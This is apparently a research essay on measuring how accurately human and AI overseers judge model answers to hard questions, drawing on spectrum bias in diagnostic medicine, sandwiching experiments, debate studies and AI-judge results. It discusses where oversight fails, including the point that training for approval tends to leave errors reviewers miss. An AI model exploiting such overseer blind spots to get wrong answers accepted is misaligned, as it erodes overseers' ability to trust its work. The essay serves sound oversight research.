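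Answers are missing not at random if the overseer's accuracy still differs between settled and unsettled questions with the same recorded features. Suppose experts settled the 30 most straightforward of the 100 less checkable questions, and the overseer was right on 55% of those. If its accuracy over all 100 is 40%, it must be right on about 34% of the other 70. Reweighting by checkability now predicts 56.9% accuracy on the 80 unsettled questions, but the true figure is 38.1%. This error can't be detected from the scored verdicts, because they all come from the settled questions.

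### Questions on which experts disagree

Many research questions would fail the admission rules of either benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) calls such tasks fuzzy because reasonable experts may disagree about them, unlike crisp tasks such as mathematical proofs, on which experts reliably agree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, but the paper is about the hard ones.

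One of its examples is deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to try out. Another is combining ten research papers that support the same conclusion. The ten may all be wrong if they share a false assumption, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results would be. Someone has to judge how far the ten depend on each other, and the paper argues that misjudging this can lead to a badly overconfident conclusion even when the individual results are correct.

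Expert agreement doesn't guarantee a correct reference answer either. The paper gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves and that 19th-century physicists widely believed in. A testbed built in 1880 on the agreement of two physicists could have included a question about the aether, and an overseer who rejected the accepted answer would have lost a point.

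To study such tasks, the paper proposes two kinds of stand-in with known answers: tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, as in sandwiching, and research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. Both are more realistic than exam questions, but both include only questions that someone has already settled. If the questions researchers settle are also the ones overseers judge best, a test on completed research will overstate accuracy on unsettled research.

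Some questions may have no correct answer. *FindTheFlaws* contains 18 questions about the constructed language Lojban where the community disputes the rule. Other questions omit necessary information. One physics problem that Ansari and colleagues repaired asked for an energy without defining the units of spin, and two standard conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. Until someone specifies the convention, an overseer who accepts or rejects one of those answers is neither right nor wrong, so accuracy has no meaning. Unsolved questions are different because they have a correct answer, so the overseer's verdict is right or wrong even though nobody can tell which.

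### Why a testbed may understate accuracy

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly can make a testbed harder than real use. At HLE's release, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and o1 got 8.0%, which Phan and colleagues attribute partly to the filter. People ask many questions that models can answer, so an assistant that fails almost every testbed question will help an overseer more in practice than on the test. The effect fades with newer models, because the organisers filtered only against models from 2024. GPQA Diamond similarly understates the accuracy of unaided non-experts, because it excludes the questions that most of them answered correctly.

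Some testbeds also contain errors that people designed to be hard to spot. For *FindTheFlaws*, experts were instructed to write flawed solutions to the GPQA questions that would convince a non-expert, even one with time to search the internet. An ordinary model's mistakes may be more obvious, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training a model for human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Future models' mistakes could therefore be at least as subtle as the designed ones.

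These biases could offset selection on answerability, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. In the example of 200 hard questions, suppose a filter removes only checkable questions and the overseer's accuracy on each kind stays the same. The filter would have to remove about 95% of the settled checkable questions to bring measured accuracy down to 43.8%. If it removed half of them, measured accuracy would still be 58%.

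Many questions have no reference answer only because nobody has spent the time or money to find one. Ansari and colleagues audited 56 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions, because they lacked experts for the rest. Zhai and colleagues label each of their 689 unsettled questions with the kind of specialist it needs, so some of those may also be unsettled only because no suitable specialist has tried them. Overseers may do as well on neglected questions as on those in a testbed. Adding 80 questions that nobody had tried, half of them checkable, to the 80 unsettled ones in the example would raise the overseer's accuracy on the whole set from 43.8% to 49.4%.

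Researchers can pay experts to work on a random sample of unanswered deployment questions and estimate how many are unanswered only because no one has worked on them enough. They can then also score the overseer's verdicts on the questions the experts settle, which no testbed had selected.

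## What medicine found when test accuracy was carried between patient groups

Diagnostic medicine also has to carry accuracy figures from one group of patients to another, but doctors can often measure a test again in the second group and see how wrong the first figure was. In 1978, the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein examined why promising new tests so often disappointed in ordinary practice. According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent how a test will perform if it includes too narrow a range of sick or healthy people.

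A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom it detects, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Both depend on how many people are close to the cutoff for having the disease. Suppose that people have diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 millimoles per litre, and that a test applies this cutoff to measurements that have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test misses 34% of people whose true level is 7.2, but only 2% of those at 8.0. Its sensitivity is therefore 98% in a study where every patient with diabetes is at 8.0, but 82% in a clinic where half are at 7.2 and half are at 8.0.

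In simulations of this kind by Usher-Smith and colleagues, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when 20% of people were ill and everyone's true values lay on a single bell curve. When the sick and the healthy formed two clusters with few people in between, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. Researchers can create such clusters by recruiting sick people from a hospital and healthy people from somewhere else.

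The difference can change a treatment decision. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a family doctor wants to test patients with upper respiratory symptoms for bacterial infection, which 10% of them have. In one report, which compared infected hospital patients with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. A patient who tests positive would then have a 78% chance of being infected. In a second report, on the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%, which lowers the chance to 50%.

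When an overseer checks a model's answer, an error is the closest counterpart of a disease, and a glaring error corresponds to a severe case. A medical test's sensitivity corresponds to the overseer's specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. A testbed full of glaring errors would overstate that share in the same way.

### The same test on different patients

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (2021) by removing difficult cases from a single dataset. The dataset contained 856 blood samples from a population survey in Germany, and the reference was a laboratory measurement of how strongly each sample neutralised the virus. They calculated the accuracy of several antibody tests on all the samples, then removed 241 samples with neutralisation values between 1 and 100, on either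 side of the cut-off of 20, and recalculated accuracy on the remaining 615.

| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, clear-cut samples | Sensitivity its developers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| The researchers' own test | 89.2% | 98.2% | 96% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Without the borderline samples, the YHLO test appeared to miss 4.1% of positive samples instead of 14.7%. Specificity hardly changed for any of the four tests. The two Roche tests also looked equally good on the clear-cut samples, although in the full set one missed twice as many positives as the other. Einhauser and colleagues had fixed the exclusion rule in advance and ran the analysis only once, so they did not choose the range to exaggerate the effect. GPQA Diamond may have a similar bias, because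 it keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly.

Differences between real populations can be larger. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, studied how well pathologists detect *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in stained tissue, using a DNA test as the reference. The same experienced pathologists examined samples from patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. They detected 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese samples (96% sensitivity) but only 63 of 95 in the Mozambican samples (66%).

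Lunet and colleagues think the Mozambican patients had fewer bacteria in their stomachs than the Portuguese patients. Of the infections both methods detected, 21% were mild in Mozambique and 5% in Portugal. The explanation is plausible, but the pathologists could not grade the infections they had missed.

The DNA test found infection in 98% of the Portuguese patients and 93% of the Mozambicans, so comparing base rates would have done little to reveal the problem. The pathologists reported infection in 64% of the Mozambicans. Someone who corrected that figure using the pathologists' sensitivity on the Portuguese patients, assuming no false positives, would have estimated an infection rate of 66%, 27 points too low.

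### When the meaning of a result changes

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, distinguish variation in sensitivity and specificity from variation in what a result means for the patient. They call the first a spectrum effect. It becomes a spectrum bias if it also changes the test's likelihood ratios. For a positive result,

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity),

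and multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. A test with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 94% has a ratio of 10, and so does one with 90% and 91%. At the same base rate, a positive result from either test means the same thing. Negative results have a ratio of their own, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, and here the two tests differ, with 0.43 and 0.11. Sensitivity and specificity cannot change without changing at least one of the two ratios, so in practice the distinction depends on whether the change is large enough to detect.

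Elie and Coste applied this to 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test. All also had a colposcopy (a magnified examination of the cervix), followed by a biopsy if anything looked abnormal.

| | Women | With disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio, positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 1,320 | 5% | 70% | 94% | 12.3 |
| Referred after an abnormal smear | 461 | 62% | 93% | 60% | 2.3 |

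The smear caught more of the disease among referred women, but it also gave many more healthy women a false alarm. A referred woman with a positive smear had a 79% chance of disease. A doctor who used the likelihood ratio from routine screening would have estimated 95%.

Part of the gap came from the people reading the smears. When two pathologists reread the slides without knowing the women's histories and resolved their disagreements, specificity among referred women rose from 60% to 77%. In these rereadings, the setting had no detectable effect on the likelihood ratios after adjustment for age and infection with human papillomavirus, the cause of cervical cancer. Overseers who know they are judging hard questions might likewise become more suspicious and reject more answers, including correct ones. A testbed that presents its questions as an ordinary quiz would not measure this effect.

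### Reviews of many tests

Several reviews have looked for such variation across many tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite one of 23 meta-analyses, each combining studies of a single test. Sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in about a third of the meta-analyses. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence.

Both measures varied in a larger set of 6,909 studies from reviews by the Cochrane Collaboration, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. In the quarter of studies where disease was most common, the odds that a test detected a sick person were 1.47 times those in the quarter where it was rarest, and the odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% where disease was rarest would have about 85% and 81% where it was most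 common.

These associations may not reflect real changes in accuracy. Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated 10,000 studies for each of several possible explanations. When some patients were simply harder to diagnose than others, prevalence and accuracy were almost uncorrelated. A correlation appeared if the feature that made patients harder to diagnose also made them more likely to have the disease. It also appeared, often more strongly, if the reference test made mistakes.

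To see why a faulty reference has this effect, suppose a test has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the reference test catches every case but wrongly labels 5% of healthy people as sick. If 10% of people have the disease, almost a third of those the reference labels sick are healthy. The test correctly clears most of these healthy people, but the researchers count those results as missed cases, so measured sensitivity is 65% instead of 90%. If 50% of people have the disease, measured sensitivity is 86%.

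Faulty answer keys could similarly distort how an overseer's measured accuracy changes with difficulty. Auditors have found many wrong reference answers in the hardest benchmarks, so part of an overseer's apparent decline on harder questions may come from errors in the key. Extrapolating the whole decline would then underestimate the overseer's accuracy.

Other reviews compared study designs. A case-control study recruits people already known to be sick and a separate group of healthy people, which leaves out many doubtful cases. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests. It measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in a sick person divided by the odds in a healthy one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) reports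 that case-control studies overstated performance threefold. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16, and tripling that is equivalent to raising both to 87%.

In a later set of 487 studies, the five that compared severe cases with healthy people overstated accuracy almost fivefold, though with so few studies the 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 37. Less extreme selection had a smaller effect, which was estimated more precisely. Studies that did not enrol every eligible patient in turn had diagnostic odds ratios about 50% higher than those that did. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. In a study that enrolled consecutive patients, scans by emergency clinicians had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that recruited patients in other ways reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity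 of at least 91.8%.

Case-control designs don't always inflate accuracy. *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests* (2024) reports similar results with and without case-control studies. So does *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), although excluding them left only five studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* (2026), a review of AI systems that detect bone death in the hip, even reports the opposite pattern. Sensitivity was 89% and specificity 93% in eight studies with healthy controls, compared with 95% and 96% in four studies whose controls had other diseases. The two groups of studies may have differed in other ways too. Because the results vary this much, dividing a new test's odds ratio by three wouldn't reliably correct its accuracy.

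### Tailored meta-analysis

A clinic would ideally rely on studies of patients like its own. *Tailored meta-analysis* (Willis, Coomar and Baragilly, 2019) explains the method of that name, which Willis and Hyde developed to choose such studies using the clinic's records. The clinic counts how many of its tests are positive and estimates how common the disease is, for example by checking a sample of patients with the reference test. Only some combinations of sensitivity and specificity fit these two figures, by the same equation that links an overseer's acceptance rate to its error rates. The analysts exclude published studies whose results are too far from all of these combinations and pool the rest.

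Tailoring can change the result considerably. Willis and colleagues applied it to a checklist for diagnosing streptococcal throat infections. All 12 published studies together gave a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 79%. When they used data from one British practice to exclude five of the studies, the remaining seven gave a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 88%.

Freeman, Willis and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing outcomes from tailored meta-analysis*, used British primary care records on a stool test for inflammatory bowel disease to check whether tailored estimates are closer to the truth. Of the patients tested, 40.4% had a positive result and 3.5% had the disease, so nearly all the positive results must be false alarms. Sampling error aside, the equation therefore puts specificity between about 60% and 62%, but it barely restricts sensitivity. The records also showed who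 was diagnosed within six months, so Freeman and colleagues could measure the test's accuracy directly.

| | Studies pooled | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured in primary care | | 93% | 61% |
| Ordinary meta-analysis | 14 | 94% | 67% |
| Tailored, stricter selection | 3 | 87% | 65% |
| Tailored, looser selection | 9 | 98% | 68% |

Neither tailored estimate was closer to the measured accuracy than the ordinary one. Half of the 14 studies reported a sensitivity of 100%, which both selection methods handle badly. But unlike ordinary pooling, the stricter selection produced an estimate compatible with the positive rate and prevalence in primary care.

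Researchers could choose among testbeds in the same way, using the overseer's acceptance rate at deployment, but they would also need the base rate, which they can't measure without reference answers. Suppose the overseer accepts 70% of answers and does no worse than chance. The acceptance rate alone would then rule out only testbeds where the overseer accepted less than 70% of correct answers or more than 70% of wrong ones.

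### How far the analogy with overseers goes

Medical studies are good evidence that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary between patient groups. An overseer's accuracy probably also varies between sets of questions, because subtle errors are harder to notice than glaring ones. But the size of the effect differs so much between medical tests that we can't use it to predict how much accuracy a particular overseer will lose on harder questions.

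Clinics with more disease often see more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so sensitivity tends to rise with prevalence. Models make more errors on harder questions, but those errors may also be harder to detect, in which case an overseer would catch a smaller share of them. Adjusting an overseer's accuracy by the medical relationship with prevalence could therefore make the estimate worse.

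Question difficulty is also harder to define than the severity of many diseases. Blood glucose, for example, has a unit and an agreed threshold, and a laboratory can measure it in any patient. Nobody has a comparable measurement of how hard an answer is to check.

Training a model on an overseer's verdicts can leave it with mostly the errors that the overseer misses, whereas a patient's disease doesn't adapt to the test. The medical equivalent would be a screening programme that removed the tumours its scans could detect and then relied on the same scans to find the rest.

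Medicine can also usually obtain a later diagnosis, when symptoms develop, a surgeon operates, or a better test becomes available. But researchers may stop waiting too early. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of magnetic resonance imaging for early multiple sclerosis in which average follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years. Studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity, perhaps because some apparent false alarms were patients who had not yet developed the disease.

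Some research questions will also be answered later, but people may have to make a decision before then, and other questions may never be settled. All the patient comparisons described here relied on a reference test in both groups. Without the DNA test, the pathologists in the *Helicobacter* study would have seen only that fewer Mozambicans appeared to be infected, and could have concluded that the infection was less common in Mozambique.

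## Sandwiching experiments with human overseers

For human overseers, the closest equivalent to measuring one medical test in two groups of patients is comparing separate studies. In a 2022 experiment, people with an AI assistant did much better than the assistant alone. In two experiments published in 2025, assisted people did no better than the AI alone. The 2025 questions were harder for the participants, but the experiments also differed in many other ways.

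### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI, five for each of two tasks. One task used exam questions from MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that participants had five minutes to consult. Each person answered 100 four-option questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model, then another 100 without it.

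| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Participant with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for expert humans | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, participants beat the model's best result on its own by about 10 points on both tasks. Their average confidence on MMLU also rose from 54% to 80%. When a confidence-weighted vote of the participants reached the maximum of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time.

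These figures cover four of the five participants on each task. Bowman and colleagues left out one person who scored 84% on MMLU without help, when the others averaged 57%, and one who scored 89% on QuALITY, when the others averaged 49%. Both beat the model's best result, so they did not fit an experiment about people who know less than the model. The researchers thought the two were probably very good at trivia and speed-reading, though they couldn't fully rule out cheating.

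The exclusion makes sense for sandwiching, but it limits how far the result applies to other overseers. The two excluded people did better alone than the average remaining participant did with the model, so they had less to gain from it and might even have lost accuracy by listening to it. An expert working in their own field may resemble them more than the remaining participants. Four people per task is also too few to show how much overseers differ, and more questions per person would not have fixed that.

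### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues thought participants had benefited from how they questioned the model, for example by resetting the conversation and asking again. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found two patterns that fit this explanation poorly. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They were also less likely to be right if they had reset the conversation. Both patterns also appeared in a replication Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.

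Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may often have answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model otherwise. The transcripts don't prove this, because people may talk longer about harder questions whatever their strategy. But arithmetic shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain on MMLU.

Suppose participants either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. To score 57% alone, they must have known about 43% of the answers and guessed a quarter of the others correctly. If they had instead copied the model on the 57% they didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those, they would have scored 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is what they actually scored. The match is partly luck, since the model may do worse on questions that people don't know and better when people prompt it well.

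The same arithmetic gives 72% to 77% on QuALITY, depending on how people prompt the model, and participants scored 77%. The strategy is a less likely explanation here, because participants had no time to read the stories and the number of messages had no detectable relation to accuracy. Participants reported asking the model for quotations and then looking for them in the text, which is a real check but requires a text that contains the answer.

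For an overseer who answers what they know and defers otherwise,

gain over the model = share of questions known × (overseer's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them).

On MMLU the gain is 0.43 × (100 − 57), or about 18 points over the model's score when asked directly. The gain shrinks if the overseer knows fewer answers, or if a better model already knows the answers the overseer knows. An overseer who knows nothing accepts every answer under this strategy, so accuracy equals the base rate. A testbed that mixes familiar and unfamiliar questions can therefore show a large average gain even though the overseer adds nothing on the unfamiliar ones.

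### Chatting with a model about specialist questions

Recchia and colleagues next tried questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and gave each of them four questions with two options each. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants answered alone, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and answered again, typically spending about seven minutes on each question. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and had received the questioning tips that resulted from the 2022 experiment.

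The researchers chose each participant's four questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got exactly three right. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, significantly below the model's 75%. Relying on their own knowledge could not have helped them much, because they were poor at recognising what they knew. On questions where they said they were doing more than guessing, their own answers were right only 60% of the time, so they would have done better to copy the model on those too.

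With two options, choosing the answer the model didn't give amounts to rejecting the model's answer. Participants were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. Together with their overall accuracy, this gives approximate figures for the other questions:

| | Participant agrees with the model | Participant disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 473 | 103 | 576 |
| Model wrong | 120 | 72 | 192 |

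Sensitivity was therefore about 82% and specificity 37.5%. By disagreeing with the model, participants corrected 72 errors but introduced about 103 new ones. Their verdicts were still somewhat informative, since about 80% of the answers they accepted were right, compared with 75% of all the model's answers.

An overseer with these error rates is more accurate than the model only when the model is right less than about 68% of the time. Suppose harder questions lowered the model's accuracy to 50% while the overseer's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Participants would score 60%, ten points above the model, but only 57% of the answers they accepted would be correct. An overseer's lead over the model can therefore grow while the answers they accept become less likely to be correct.

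Even the specificity of 37.5% overstates how well participants found errors. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which a participant had overruled a wrong answer. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat. In another 12, participants had clicked the wrong option, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the model's errors, participants noticed that the model had contradicted itself or worked out the answer from information it gave them. Errors would be harder to detect this way in a model that contradicted itself less.

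Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73% and the others 69%, but there was no significant overall benefit. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped on questions that the model got wrong. This is a reason to report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers, since a small change in total accuracy can hide a larger change in specificity.

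### Checking the answer online

The other experiment gave people more time and access to the web, because seven minutes with a chatbot and no outside sources is a weak check. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 British freelancers at least $17.50 per question to work through 48 questions each over several weeks, again on law, medicine and Lojban. For each question, participants gave a probability for each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised their probabilities again. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

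Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. They scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%. The lists may not have been good enough to help. For questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of the listed points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat, but on average it didn't expose the errors. Participants' written explanations suggest this happened because some found nothing that specifically contradicted the model and took this as evidence that it was right. In a field they didn't know, they could easily have missed or misunderstood the relevant evidence. The last 39 participants earned a $15 bonus for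 most correct answers, yet their confidence in wrong answers also rose.

This failure would be hard to notice without reference answers. A reviewer would see from the records that people spent 20 minutes checking an answer and became more certain of it, which also happens when checking succeeds.

Recchia and colleagues also asked ten people to research the questions without seeing any AI answer. They scored 73% on average, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but the results suggest that seeing the model's answer pulled people's accuracy towards the model's own.

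If so, having people research a question before they see the model's answer might be a better check. For example, if a person is right 73% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the answers they agree on for two-option questions are right 89% of the time. Errors on hard questions probably overlap, which would lower this figure, but a person who has already read the model's answer can't provide an independent check at all.

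### An informal test of transport

The 2022 and 2025 studies together show what could have happened if someone had relied on the 2022 result to predict how well human oversight would work on specialist questions.

| | MMLU, 2022 | Chat, 2025 | Online research, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 52-billion-parameter assistant | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Participants counted | 4 | 192 | 106 |
| Questions each, with the model | 100 | 4 | 48 |
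| Options per question | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| People without the model | 57% | 55% | 73% (ten people, using the web) |
| Model alone | 57–66% | 75% | 75% |
| People with the model | 75% | 71% | 73–74% |

Unaided participants scored 57% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, and 55% in the chat experiment, where guessing between two gives 50%. Correcting for guessing, they knew about 43% of the MMLU answers and only about 10% of those in the chat experiment. Adding the earlier 10-point gain to GPT-3.5's 75% would have predicted 85% accuracy, which is 14 points too high.

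Carrying over the 75% accuracy from MMLU would have been only 4 points off, because opposing effects partly cancelled out. Participants knew fewer answers, which lowered their score, while the better model and the smaller number of options raised it. A close match between two overall figures is therefore weak evidence that an overseer's accuracy carries over.

We can't attribute the lost advantage to difficulty alone, because the model, the participants and the question format also changed. The 2022 participants also practised on many more questions and saw the correct answer after each one. The exclusions differed too, because in the chat experiment Recchia and colleagues replaced people who rushed or failed questions about the instructions, not people who knew too much.

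The later questions were also not harder for the model, which scored higher on them than the 2022 model had on MMLU. The comparison therefore shows what can happen when people know much less than the model, but not when the questions are hard for both.

Other research suggests that the 2025 result is more typical. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. When the AI was better than people at a task, people working with it usually did worse than the AI alone. When people were better, the two together usually did better than either alone.

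### Comparing difficulties within one study

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by using one model and one source of participants for all its questions. It compares GPT-5-mini's answers with those of more than 420 people without specialist training. The table shows five of the eight datasets in the main analysis, with the people's answers combined by majority vote.

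| Questions | People alone | GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda (detecting deception) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY, hard subset | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| All eight datasets | 49.9% | 68.9% |

People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice between their answers and the model's would raise accuracy to only about 78%. Xu and colleagues tried automatic versions of the answer-or-defer strategy, which used a person's answer when the model's confidence was low. The best version scored 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the model, and the study was too small to detect such a difference reliably. The strategy was limited mainly because the model was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

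*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar imbalance on quiz questions. AI outscored people by more than 20 points on 45% of them, and people outscored AI by that much on 11%. On 18%, both were right less than 40% of the time. On these questions, an overseer can't rely on their own knowledge or the model's. Many deployment questions without reference answers are probably like this.

Xu and colleagues looked more closely at 122 of the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. People scored 28.4% alone, and the model scored 37.7%. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose to 38.3%. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. As in the 2025 experiments, help from the model raised people to roughly its own level, mostly because they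 adopted its correct answers. When the researchers analysed individual responses, some rules for combining people's answers with the model's beat both on these questions, but the majority votes showed no significant gain.

The researchers also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people only about the parts where the model was unsure. This raised accuracy by 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam but lowered it by 42 on GPQA Diamond. Each figure comes from only a few questions, so both could be far off. Still, the two datasets contain the same general kind of very hard academic question, and a stratum labelled "hard" would have included both.

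People can still improve on a model under some conditions. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people working with models that retrieve documents did better than the models alone, with larger gains for models with 3 and 8 billion parameters than for one with 70 billion. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier success in fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) combined human and AI judgements and gave people carefully designed help, and found that simply showing people the model's output often didn't work.

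Xu and colleagues tested only lay people, and experts might do much better on GPQA Diamond or Humanity's Last Exam. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how a chemist would judge chemistry answers, though they may be a better guide to how that chemist would judge answers about case law.

### Debate and access to a source text

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Experimenters often compare this with consultancy, in which only one model argues. The results depend heavily on whether the debaters can read something the judge can't.

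*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. Short debates without full access to the information failed to improve judges' accuracy on QuALITY. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a source text hidden from the judge. In the same setting, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges. They also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

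Hiding a text from the judge makes a question hard for them while ensuring that the answer exists and the debaters can find it. An unsolved research question has no such text, so the debaters have only arguments to offer. Debate may not work in that case, even if it works well when debaters can refer to a passage containing the answer.

Carro and colleagues tested human judges without a hidden text. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements in each debate. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

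| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the judges' accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing. With about 90 judges, the 95% interval around their final accuracy of 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 68%, so they may have ended up little better than guessing. Their 9-point lead over the consultancy group could also be due to chance.

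Confidence was more informative here than in the online research experiment. Across the judges who had read debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, 61% of judgements were correct. Among the 28% of judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct. Relying only on these confident judgements would have raised accuracy on these topics but left most questions undecided. The study doesn't report how accuracy changed with difficulty, so we can't tell from it whether the same threshold would work on harder questions.

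## Experiments with AI judges on hard questions and strong answerers

AI judges can grade hundreds of thousands of answers cheaply, so researchers can vary the difficulty of the questions separately from the strength of the model that answers them. The experiments with human overseers were too small for that. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They had GPT-4o and 14 open models attempt each problem 64 times, and measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. They split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty.

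Each of the 15 models also served as a judge. For every problem, it was given eight answers from each model, half of them correct where possible, but not the reference answer. It wrote out its reasoning before accepting or rejecting each answer.

### Difficulty and the strength of the answerer

Sensitivity fell steadily as problems got harder, in all three subject areas. Specificity showed no consistent trend.

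Sensitivity falls partly because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so their own mistakes can lead them to reject a correct answer. In one example, two people each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. One moves a random ball to the other's bag, then the other moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, as judge, worked out 1/5 and rejected the answer. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for such mistakes in GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems, and it found them in 39.1% of cases. It found none in the rest, so other causes must also matter.

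Comparing answers in this way can make a judge worse than a coin toss. On the hard verbal reasoning problems, the average of the judges' sensitivity and specificity was below 50%. For example, if a judge always picks a wrong option on three-option questions and accepts only answers that match its own, it rejects every correct answer, so its sensitivity is 0%. When the model is also wrong, it picks the same wrong option as the judge half the time, so specificity is 50% and the average is 25%. An extrapolation that levels off at 50% on very hard questions would overestimate this average.

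Specificity depended much more on which model had written the answer. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the weak model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the strong model Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so problem difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. Sensitivity was high for most pairs of judge and answerer, and rose slightly with the answerer's strength.

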